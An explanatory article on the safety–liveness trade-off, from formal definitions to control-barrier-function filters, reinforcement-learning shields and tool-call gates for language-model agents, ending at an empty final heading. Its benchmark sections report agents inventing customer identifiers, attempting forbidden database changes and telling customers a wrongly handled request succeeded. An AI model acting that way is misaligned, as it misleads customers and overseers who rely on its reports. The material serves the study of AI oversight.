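# The safety–liveness trade-off: controllers and AI agents that stay safe but get stuck

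## What safety and liveness mean

In computer science, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens in a running system, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Two traffic lights at a crossing that stay red forever satisfy a safety property, that no cars collide, but fail a liveness property, that cars eventually cross. The safety–liveness trade-off arises when the protective layer that keeps a robot, self-driving car or software agent safe also prevents it from finishing its task.

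*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) models a pair of traffic lights in which each light can turn green only at the moment the other turns red. If one light starts green, the two alternate forever. If both start red, neither can ever turn green, because each is waiting for the other to turn red and both already are. The rule against two greens is the same in both cases and only the starting state differs, so a system can get stuck without having an over-strict safety requirement.

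The distinction goes back to Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs in which several processes run at once. Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms stop, as Lamport recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), so he generalised Floyd's first property to safety, which is what the program is allowed to do, and the second to liveness, which is what it must eventually do. He took the names from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent processes, where they have other meanings. Both ideas stayed informal until Lamport defined safety rigorously in 1984 and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985.

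### The definitions

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. A program that halts fits the scheme too, because its last state repeats forever: lights stuck at red have the execution red, red, red and so on. A property is a set of such sequences, and a system has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Write P for the property, σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. Then:

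- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ lies in P.

Every violation of a safety property happens by some finite moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The history up to that moment is called a bad prefix. If the two lights at the crossing must never both be green, any history that ends with both green is a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. For example, no finite history can violate the requirement that red lights eventually change, because however long they have been red, the next state may be green. Only the trivial property, which permits every execution, is both a safety property and a liveness property.

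Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property is the closure of P, which contains every execution whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of executions in P. The closure is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness property consists of P together with every execution outside the closure, so the intersection of these two sets is P. The second set is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation in it. If a history has a continuation in P, that continuation is in the set. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside the closure and are therefore in the set.

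The instruction "wait until served", given to a customer in a queue, has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part forbids the customer to do anything but wait before being served. A customer who leaves after ten minutes violates it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The liveness part requires that the customer eventually be served, so a customer who waits forever satisfies the safety part but not the liveness part. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had classified "until" simply as a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, disagreed because leaving early is a bad thing that happens at a definite point.

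### Why the two need different proofs

A safety proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. In Lamport's example from 1977, one process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another, the consumer, takes them out. The producer must never add to a full buffer and the consumer must never take from an empty one, so the proof must show that the number of messages in the buffer, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attaches a condition to each point of each program, checks that all the conditions hold initially and that no step of either process can break them, and derives the bounds on n from them. This argument doesn't require either process to take a step. Lamport even allows executions in which one process takes every step and the other takes none. These executions don't affect safety, but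 a liveness proof has to exclude them.

A liveness proof also needs a measure of the remaining work that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. For a robot, this could be the number of moves to its goal, provided the robot keeps reducing it. Distance in metres is not enough by itself, because a robot that halves its remaining distance at each step makes progress forever and never arrives.

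Alpern and Schneider turned this rule of thumb into a theorem. They wrote each property as a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence of states and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states of its own infinitely often. A safety violation is then a point where the automaton has no permitted move, and a liveness violation is an endless loop among unmarked states. Invariants are enough to rule out safety violations. Liveness proofs also need a measure for each such loop that decreases until the execution leaves it. A proof that a controller never leaves the safe states therefore does not show that it reaches its goal.

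### Deadlines and deadlock

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The light eventually turns green" is a liveness property, but "the light turns green within two minutes" is a safety property. A record with more than two minutes of red is a bad prefix, because a later green light does not undo the missed deadline. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety" and attributed this to time moving on by itself. Lamport notes in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, but it fails those that set a deadline for action.

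Real users always have some deadline, so a guarantee that a program will finish "eventually" may not be enough for them. Lamport grants that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that is certain to finish may still take a billion years, but the property is useful in practice. Proving that a program finishes is easier than proving that it finishes within a given time, and a program that never finishes will not meet any deadline. Experimenters have the opposite difficulty, because every trial ends and observation alone cannot show that a robot would never have reached its goal. When they count a robot as "stuck" in a trial with a time limit, they are counting a missed deadline, and the count depends on where they set the limit.

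A system in deadlock stops short of its goal and stays there unless something outside intervenes, while a system in livelock keeps acting but never gets closer. Lamport illustrates deadlock with two processes that share a section of code that only one may occupy at a time. Each process raises a flag, then waits until the other's flag is down before entering. This ensures that the two are never inside together, but if both raise their flags before either checks, both wait forever.

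Freedom from deadlock can be a safety property. In Lamport's sense, a system is deadlocked when no process can take a step. It enters that state at a definite moment, and the history up to that moment is a bad prefix. Writers on shared-access algorithms often use "deadlock freedom" for a stronger condition, that whenever some process is waiting, some process eventually gets in. Lamport calls this a misuse of the term but adopts it by custom. The stronger condition is a liveness property and also rules out livelock, in which processes keep taking steps without making progress. No finite history can establish livelock, because a robot that has circled an obstacle fifty times might still leave on the next lap. A proof of deadlock freedom in the narrow sense does not rule out livelock.

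### Machine closure

Any finite history can be extended to satisfy a liveness property. If the system must also satisfy a safety property, some histories that obey the safety property may have no extension that satisfies both. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives an example with a single number x. The safety property requires x to start at 1 and each step that changes it to multiply it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness property requires x to be odd infinitely often. A system that multiplies by 3 forever satisfies both. Multiplying by 2 even once is safe, but it makes x even from then on, so the system can no longer satisfy the liveness property.

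A specification is machine closed if it contains no such traps. Precisely, a safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite history that satisfies S can be continued to satisfy both S and L.

*Machine Closure* (2020), a blog post, gives a spatial example of the same problem. An agent starts at the bottom left of a grid and has to reach the top right. It may not enter a blocked region near the top, and it may move only up or to the right. Some paths reach the goal, but others lead into a pocket beside the blocked region, where the only way out would be down or to the left. The agent can't tell from the next square alone whether it belongs to the pocket, so an agent that chooses one move at a time needs foresight to satisfy both requirements.

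The trap comes from how the specification divides the requirement into S and L. Using the closure from Alpern and Schneider's theorem as the safety part removes the trap, because every finite history the closure permits is, by construction, the beginning of an execution that meets the whole requirement. For the number x, the new safety part allows only multiplication by 3, 5 or 7. On the grid, it forbids entry into the pocket. But someone has to work out beforehand where the pockets are. Lamport still recommends machine-closed specifications for systems, because without machine closure the rule for the next step isn't enough to tell whether a step is allowed.

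Machine closure also helps distinguish three reasons a system can get stuck. If no execution satisfies both S and L, the system cannot reach the goal safely. If such executions exist but the system has entered a pocket, its rule for permitted steps used too short a horizon. If the pair is machine closed and the system still stops, the controller did not take a way forward that existed.

The definition has a gap when other people or machines share the space. It requires only that a good continuation exist, even one that depends on another driver backing up. A designer who cannot count on such help needs a guarantee that holds whatever the surroundings do. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, under which the system can always continue within its safety specification against every adversary. That condition still does not require progress.

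### Controllers and their protective layers

The nominal controller is the controller or policy that pursues the task, before any protective layer changes its actions. It usually comes with a guarantee, such as that the system settles at the goal. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024) starts from the problem that this guarantee may no longer hold once the protective layer is added.

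A safety filter is a layer that changes the nominal controller's action only when needed to keep the system in a safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that leaves the proposed action unchanged if it can certify that the system will respect its constraints. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that lets it certify this.

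A shield is a safety filter for a learned policy, derived from a formal specification and a model of the environment. Engineers compute it in advance and enforce it while the policy trains or runs (*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the real environment differs from the model, the shield may block useful behaviour or fail to preserve liveness (*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

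A tool call is a language-model agent's request for an action outside the model, such as sending an email or moving money. A gate checks each proposed call before it runs and either allows or blocks it. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate that rejects a call gives the agent a reason, and the agent may then plan again. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking a call never adds a bad prefix, even if the gate blocks forever. Ray's model includes only the outside effects of the agent's actions, not the delay that a block causes, so the result does not cover tasks with deadlines.

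## What has been proved about filters that get stuck

### What blocking can guarantee

An execution monitor checks each step of a program and stops the program before a forbidden step. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. In July 2026 Ray proved a similar result for gates on the tool calls of language-model agents. A gate blocks individual calls without ending the run, and it cannot undo a call that has gone through.

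Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that the calls it lets through never form a bad prefix, and transparent, meaning that it changes nothing as long as the agent's proposals comply with the policy. The theorem is that a gate can be both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognise the policy's bad prefixes. If both conditions hold, the gate can block every call that would complete a bad prefix. If the policy is not a safety property, some forbidden execution has no bad prefix, so at every step the calls so far could still be the start of a permitted execution. A transparent gate has to let each of these calls through, and so it allows the whole forbidden execution.

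Ray's example is the policy that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the confirmation may still come, so blocking the payment would disturb an agent that was about to confirm. Once the payment has gone through, the gate cannot make the agent confirm. A stronger monitor, the edit automaton, can hold the payment in a buffer and release it when the confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide on each call before the next one arrives cannot do this, and Ray shows that letting it substitute one call for another does not help.

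Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that blocks every call forever still counts as safe. Transparency rules out such a gate, but it protects only agents whose proposals comply. If an agent keeps proposing the same forbidden call, a gate that is both sound and transparent will block it every time and the task will never finish. The theorem also assumes that the gate can tell exactly which calls break the policy. When a fallible classifier judges the calls, Ray can still certify a limit on the rate of missed violations, but the certified rule may be to block everything.

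### A robot that stops in front of a disc

A safety filter on a robot has more options than a gate, because it can bend an action instead of refusing it. Suppose that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, and that the safe set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every safe state some control satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

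where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. The filter then solves a quadratic program at every moment: among the controls that satisfy the condition, it picks the u that minimises ‖u − u_nom(x)‖², the squared distance from the nominal control.

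A robot moves in the plane and controls its velocity directly. Its goal is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at c = (3, 0), so h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − 1. The nominal control is −Kx for some matrix K. For the matrices used here, the robot would converge to the origin from any starting point if there were no obstacle.

Suppose K is the identity and the robot starts at (6, 0), directly behind the disc. It heads straight for the goal. If α(h) = ah, then at a point (s, 0) the CBF condition limits its speed towards the disc to a((s − 3)² − 1) / (2(s − 3)), which falls to zero at s = 4. The robot slows down and settles at (4, 0), where the filter adds (4, 0) to the nominal velocity of (−4, 0) and cancels it. This resting point is called an undesired equilibrium because the filter creates it. With a larger a, the robot gets there sooner.

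Whether the robot stays depends on what happens after a small push sideways. Write a position on the edge of the disc as (3 + cos θ, sin θ), so that θ = 0 is the stopping point. Where the nominal velocity points into the disc, the filter cancels the inward part and keeps the part along the edge. If K = diag(k₁, k₂), so that k₁ and k₂ are the gains on horizontal and vertical error, the robot slides along the edge at the rate

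θ′ = sin θ (3k₁ + (k₁ − k₂) cos θ).

When K is the identity, θ′ = 3 sin θ, so any small angle grows. The robot slides round the disc until the straight line to the goal is clear, then drives along it. The slide takes longer if the robot starts closer to exact alignment. Sliding one radian takes about 2.3 time units from a starting angle of a thousandth of a radian, and about 4.6 from a millionth.

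With K = diag(1, 5), θ′ = sin θ (3 − 4 cos θ), which is close to −θ for small angles. The point (4, 0) is now stable, so the robot also stops there when it starts nearby. On the edge, it slides back to that point from anywhere within about 41 degrees. Two more equilibria sit at that angle, one on each side, and both are unstable. If the robot starts beyond them, it gets round the obstacle. The robot gets trapped because the vertical gain pulls it back to the line through the obstacle and the goal faster than the horizontal gain moves it round the edge. This happens once k₂ exceeds 4k₁.

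In this example, the robot could drive round the disc to the goal from every safe point, including (4, 0), so safety and progress never conflict and the two requirements are machine closed. The robot stops because the quadratic program picks the nearest allowed velocity at each moment without comparing routes.

### How general the problem is

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that programs of this kind can create stable traps. Engineers had already used such programs for years on walking robots, cruise control and teams of robots. The program in the paper uses a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the goal that should keep decreasing, instead of a separate nominal controller. It treats the decrease as a soft constraint, which can be relaxed to satisfy the CBF condition.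 In the paper's simulation with a circular obstacle, even a robot that starts well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), fails to reach the goal.

They proved that an equilibrium on the obstacle's edge is stable if the level curves of V bend more sharply there than the edge does. The same comparison explains the disc example, where −Kx is the direction of steepest descent of V = ½xᵀKx. At (4, 0), the level curve of V has curvature 1/4 when K is the identity and 5/4 when K = diag(1, 5). The disc's edge has curvature 1, so only K = diag(1, 5) meets the condition for stability.

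In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2024) located all the equilibria of this program for a much wider class of systems. Some lie in the interior of the safe set, away from any obstacle, where the softened pull towards the goal balances the system's own drift. Changing p, the penalty for relaxing the condition on V, can remove these but may still leave undesired equilibria on the boundary. In one of their examples, the goal is the only interior equilibrium when p is below 16/105, but with p = 0.1 the simulated paths end at two undesired points on the boundary. With p = 1 or 10, they end at undesired points in the interior. Tan and Dimarogonas also proved that some boundary equilibria remain for every choice of p. This happens when V and h increase in the same direction at the point and the system's drift does not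 carry it away from the obstacle.

A filter wrapped around a nominal controller, as in the disc example, behaves better in one respect. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, proved that it can create undesired equilibria only on the boundary. With the quadratic program above, a boundary point x* is one exactly when

f(x*) + g(x*)u_nom(x*) = δ g(x*)g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

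At these points, the nominal motion heads into the forbidden region along a direction that the filter's correction can cancel completely. The points are the same for every α and every valid h that describes the safe set, so changing either cannot remove a trap.

A filtered system can also end in livelock. In the plane, Mestres and colleagues rule out endless cycles if α is linear and steep enough. In three dimensions, they construct a counterexample in which the obstacle is a ball and one path circles on its surface forever, for every choice of h and α.

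Other paths run off to infinity. Mestres and colleagues show that for any linear system with fewer controls than state variables, there is a safe set, bounded by a flat surface, in which some starting states escape to infinity under every controller that keeps the system safe. No filter can fix this, because no safe route to the goal exists from those states. Only a different constraint or a different machine would help.

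Very simple systems can show these failures. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) studied a linear system in the plane with one control, a stable nominal controller and a single straight line it must not cross. They reduced its behaviour to three numbers: the damping of the nominal system, the filter gain α, and a number k whose sign depends only on the system being controlled and the constraint. If k is zero or positive, the system reaches the goal from every start. If k is negative, the filter creates an unstable equilibrium on the line, and the system never reaches the goal from some safe starts, whatever the gains of the nominal controller.

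The filter gain α can't remove the equilibrium, but it does affect which starts lead to the goal. For a lightly damped system with k = −0.5, Kiss and colleagues found a threshold at α = 0.2955. Below it, the starts that lead to the goal fill the inside of a closed orbit, and paths that begin just outside the orbit move away from it. Above the threshold, the orbit no longer exists, but the equilibrium still keeps some starts from reaching the goal.

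### Traps that can only be made unstable

With a single bounded obstacle in the plane, no continuous controller can bring the system safely to the goal from every safe start, however it is tuned. Mestres and colleagues base this on a 1987 result by Daniel Koditschek. The system passes the obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others. If the control varies continuously with position, there must be starts in between from which the system does neither. If there are also no cycles and no paths to infinity, the system ends at an undesired equilibrium from those starts.

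Mestres and colleagues also show that if every equilibrium is either stable or a saddle, which attracts paths along one line and repels them on both sides of it, there is exactly one more saddle than stable points, so the total is odd. In the disc example, there is one saddle when K is the identity, and there are two saddles and one stable point when K = diag(1, 5). The best a designer can do is a single saddle. The set of starting points that lead to it has zero area, so a real robot with any noise in its motion will almost never stay there.

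For a disc and a linear system with as many independent controls as state variables, some linear nominal controller always achieves this. That controller doesn't have to be slower. Mestres and colleagues prove that the same pair of eigenvalues, which set how fast the unfiltered system converges, can occur with either a stable trap or a single saddle. Swapping the two gains in the disc example, so that K = diag(5, 1), gives θ′ = sin θ (15 + 4 cos θ), and the only undesired equilibrium is the unstable one at (4, 0).

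For a system with a single control and a U-shaped obstacle, Mestres and colleagues found a point on the inner wall of the U that is a stable trap under every linear controller that stabilises the unfiltered system. Their argument does not rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids it. Koditschek's obstruction also depends on continuity, so it does not apply to a planner that chooses a side, remembers the choice and sticks to it.

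Shrinking the safe set can remove the traps, if the designer is free to do so. When the safe set is the region where a Lyapunov function of the nominal controller stays below some level, the nominal controller keeps the system inside it, so the filter never intervenes. However, the robot then has less space to operate in. In the disc example with K the identity and V = ½‖x‖², any such region that avoids the obstacle must lie within distance 2 of the origin, which excludes the robot at (6, 0).

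### Repairs and what they assume

The robot stops at points on the obstacle's edge where the gradients of V and h are parallel. Reis and colleagues therefore let the controller rotate V about the goal and add a constraint that keeps the gradients from lining up near the edge. In their simulations, paths that used to end at the obstacle reach the goal. Their theorem requires full control of the system's motion and a V that is not the same in all directions. Tan and Dimarogonas object that it also assumes the enlarged program always has a solution. Their own modified program builds in a nominal controller and needs no assumptions beyond those of the original program. It removes all undesired equilibria in the interior and one kind on the boundary, but it guarantees that the robot reaches the goal only when it starts close enough to it.

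A more ambitious repair changes the set that the filter protects. The reach-avoid problem is to reach a target set without ever entering a forbidden one, and solving it gives the set of all states from which this is still possible. A filter that keeps the system in this reach-avoid set never lets it enter a pocket with no safe way out, but the system may still never reach the target. In the disc example, every safe point belongs to the reach-avoid set, so a robot can rest at (4, 0) forever without leaving the set.

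Adding a deadline turns arrival into a safety property, which a filter can enforce. Given a time limit T, the filter permits at time t only those states from which the robot can still reach the target safely in the remaining T − t. The permitted set shrinks as time runs out, and eventually the filter has to send the robot round the disc. The guarantee requires a start from which the deadline is achievable, an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, and the permitted set itself. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that sets of this kind are hard to compute for systems with many state variables, especially when the controls have limits.

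Their own filter, published in October 2026, requires only recurrence, meaning that the system may leave a given set but must return within a time T. In their example, a drone moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can determine its position only where sin x is positive. It starts at 0, its goal is at 9π/2, and it must never go longer than π without determining its position. An ordinary CBF filter would keep the drone between 0 and π forever. Under the recurrence requirement, the drone can cross each gap, which is π long, at full speed and determine its position again just in time.

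A set can satisfy the requirement if and only if, from every state in the set, some control can bring the system back before the deadline. To avoid computing all the states from which a return is possible, van Wijk and colleagues assume one backup controller that is known to return the system. A CBF keeps that return possible, and a timer switches to the backup when the nominal controller would otherwise miss the deadline. They call recurrence a form of liveness, but its deadline makes it formally a safety property. Recurrence also doesn't require the system to reach its final goal. A drone that keeps leaving and returning forever meets the requirement, and reaching 9π/2 still depends on the nominal controller.

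Shields can enforce liveness with no deadline if they have a map of the environment. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that covers every property a Büchi automaton can express. It uses strategy templates, which summarise infinitely many successful strategies as local rules about moves. For example, if a robot must keep returning to a charging station, a template can require that if it keeps coming back to a certain junction, it also keeps taking the exit towards the station. The shield can check such a rule against the robot's history, without waiting for an infinite future. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single strategy.

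The shield applies these rules to a learned policy that chooses actions probabilistically. It raises the probability of the moves that the template still requires, and an enforcement parameter γ sets how strongly. An operator can increase γ while the robot runs, for instance when its battery is low. Unlike Ray's transparent gate, the shield can change what the robot does before anything has gone wrong, so it can cause progress that the gate could only permit.

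The method needs to know which states each move can lead to, but not how likely each outcome is. Its guarantee holds only from states where some strategy can succeed. Anand and colleagues also prove that a small enough γ keeps the policy's expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, provided the robot can get from any of those states to any other. The result therefore doesn't cover tasks in which a move can't be undone. A small γ also makes the robot carry out its required visits less often.

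## What controlled experiments found

### Robots at doorways and crossings

Two robots that reach a narrow doorway at the same time can avoid colliding by both stopping. In *Deadlock-free, safe, and decentralized multi-robot navigation in social mini-games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of robots at a doorway, in a hallway and at a crossing of corridors. Three established navigation methods that could not resolve deadlocks had a collision rate of 0% and a deadlock rate of 100% in all three settings.

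One of these methods, MPC-CBF, plans a short way ahead and uses CBF constraints to prevent collisions. Chandra and colleagues built a controller that adds a liveness constraint to this scheme. When the robots are close to deadlock, the constraint requires their speeds to differ by at least a set factor (2 at the doorway and the crossing). Each robot makes the smallest change of speed that achieves this, so one slows down and the other goes first. The deadlock rate fell to 0%, and the collision rate stayed at 0%. Both controllers use CBF constraints to avoid collisions, so collision avoidance did not make the deadlocks inevitable.

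Several rival methods also had no collisions or deadlocks. One nudges the robots at random, another relies on a central planner, and a third auctions the right of way. The methods differed mainly in how smoothly the robots moved. At the doorway, robots with random nudges strayed 1.87 metres from their preferred paths on average, compared with 0.09 metres under the liveness constraint. Only CADRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, had collisions. It never deadlocked, but its collision rate at the doorway was 50%.

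The 100% deadlock rate comes from settings chosen to bring robots into conflict, so it does not measure how often robots get stuck in ordinary use. Chandra and colleagues give no trial counts with these percentages. Their tests on physical robots were small. In one, they sent two model cars through a doorway at five combinations of speeds, and the cars got through in the three that satisfied the liveness constraint. If two robots have exactly equal speeds, a central auction has to decide which goes first, so the method is not always decentralised.

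### Training the trap away

A single robot can also get stuck at an obstacle, and whether it does depends partly on its nominal controller. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), Chen, Mestres and colleagues automated the search for a better controller. Their program simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points. It scores each run by the robot's final squared distance from the goal, plus a tenth of the squared distance accumulated on the way, and adjusts the controller to lower the average score. Every update keeps the nominal controller stable, and the filter enforces safety throughout.

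The program adjusts the nominal gains, the slope of α and the weights in the filter's quadratic program, which set the penalty for correcting in each direction. Changing these weights can change a trap's stability even if the nominal controller stays the same. In the disc example with K = diag(1, 5), the resting point at (4, 0) becomes unstable when the weight on vertical corrections is less than four fifths of the weight on horizontal ones. The filter then pushes the robot round the edge faster than the vertical gain pulls it back.

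Chen and colleagues tested the method in three simulations of a robot that controls its velocity directly in the plane. The first confined the robot to a disc. The system had two undesired equilibria before training, one of them stable, and none were visible afterwards. In the second, with one round obstacle, training removed a stable trap and apparently left a single unstable equilibrium, the best possible result for this kind of controller. The third had five elliptical obstacles in a walled area. Training removed three stable traps, leaving only unstable equilibria. In all three simulations, every path shown after training reached the goal without leaving the safe set.

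These results show that the traps came from the choice of controller and filter, but only for a very simple machine. The method covers linear systems with linear nominal controllers, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot. They also judged the results by simulated paths, which can miss unstable equilibria. For the second simulation before training, for instance, they report only the stable trap, although the counting rule of Mestres and colleagues implies that there were also two saddles.

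### Shields with an adjustable setting

A shield for a learned policy can be so strict that the policy never explores enough to learn its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2018) proposed a shield that engineers can loosen while it runs. The shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much more risk it allows. If the safest action has a 1% risk of a violation, a δ of 0.5 permits actions with a risk of up to 2%. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

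The shield never blocks the safest action, so the policy always has an action available, though not necessarily one that makes progress. Jansen and colleagues tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated service robots in a warehouse. In both, the shielded learners committed fewer violations than unshielded ones, performed better, and needed far fewer training episodes. Loosening this shield gives the policy more freedom and increases risk, but it does not direct the policy towards the goal.

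The strategy-template shield of Anand and colleagues directs the policy, and its setting γ controls how strongly. They demonstrated it on FactoryBot, a simulated robot on a grid whose cells carry rewards. The robot learns a policy to maximize its average reward, while the shield makes it keep returning to the green cells and prevents it from hitting walls. Users can add walls or green cells during a run, and the program then recomputes the shield.

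Anand and colleagues compare maps of where the robot spends its time without a shield, with a low γ and with a high γ. Changing γ trades reward against how often the robot visits the green cells, and the walls stay forbidden throughout. In the FactoryBot demonstration, the shield is given the grid's full layout, so the results do not show how well the method works when that layout is wrong.

### A verifier that seemed to stop agents finishing

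When a gate blocks a call, a language-model agent has to find another way to finish its task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Verifier Tax* that agents rarely do. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer by reading and changing a company's database. Two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model tried every task three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

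In the first set-up, every tool call ran immediately. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that checked each action before it took effect. The third added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions. After a rejection the agent could revise its proposal, but after three rejections in a row the last version ran anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures would hardly have changed the results.

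With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the violating proposals. However, the safe success rate, the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, was below 5% in almost every condition. Sah and colleagues attribute this to agents being unable to find a permitted alternative after a proposal is blocked, but their results for each set-up suggest a different explanation. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

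| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it. Safe success rose from 0.7% to about 5% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. Overall success changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

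Rejections alone also made little difference. Among the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, the agent succeeded in 21.3% of those with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of those with rejections only, 13.1% of those with tool errors only and 7.7% of those with both. The groups were not randomised, and harder tasks may attract more rejections. But GPT-OSS-20B's success rate after a block on airline tasks, 21%, is close to its overall rate on those tasks, although Sah and colleagues call it low. Their 0% recovery rate after safety rejections in retail is based on three cases.

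The verifier's instructions may explain why so many violations got through. Over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented customer or order identifiers. In one example from the set-up without a verifier, a customer hesitates to give personal details, so the agent looks up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode. The verifier was instructed to approve calls that search for a customer's identity, so it would probably have approved this one. Intercepting most other violations would then do little to increase safe success.

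The verifier's clearest drawback was the extra computation. Set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), although the planner accounted for part of the increase.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They list the finding as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, but the table does not show this. They suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes, but agents without enforcement had just as few safe successes. They give the claim their lowest certainty rating, partly because it rests on one study. They also cite another benchmark on which the best agent, with no blocking, completed fewer than 40% of tasks within the rules.

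### Gates that helped agents finish

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports the opposite effect from a different kind of gate. The experiment used airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent. The gates were four short programs that checked each proposed database change against the airline's rules. One blocked cancellations that the fare conditions did not allow. Over 50 tasks with five trials each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. With new random seeds and three times as many trials, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

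The gates helped because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the rules forbid. If the agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the tool reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that the request was handled correctly. The benchmark then marks the task as failed because the final database is wrong. Such silent errors made up 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures. A gate blocks the change before it reaches the database, so the agent can still try something else.

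Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 blocks were all correct. Of the 42 blocks by a gate for baggage changes, 40 were wrong. In a test with five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, but removing any one of the others raised it.

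A control experiment on eight retail tasks supports this explanation. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so the gates had little to add. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. This drop could also be due to chance, though a programming error in a gate had blocked some corrected attempts that the tools would have accepted.

An agent can score higher on this benchmark without giving the customer what they asked for. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid, and the right outcome is to leave the booking alone. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. Here a blocked call counts towards success, so part of the gain measures safety rather than progress. The score also ignores any rules broken on the way to a correct database, so 42.0% is not a safe success rate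 and is not comparable with the figures from Sah and colleagues.

Gates can still leave an agent in livelock, which Ray's theorem allows. In one task, gpt-4o-mini kept running into the same rejection and failed all five trials. It also failed all five without the gates.

The agents in these two studies are mostly small or older models. The most recent is gpt-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates. It still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 trials. The gain has not been replicated, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. gpt-5.2 appears to have done worse with the gates on three tasks, so gates tuned for one model may block too much for another. Sah and colleagues likewise caution that larger models may recover from a block differently.

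### A gate that blocked most calls

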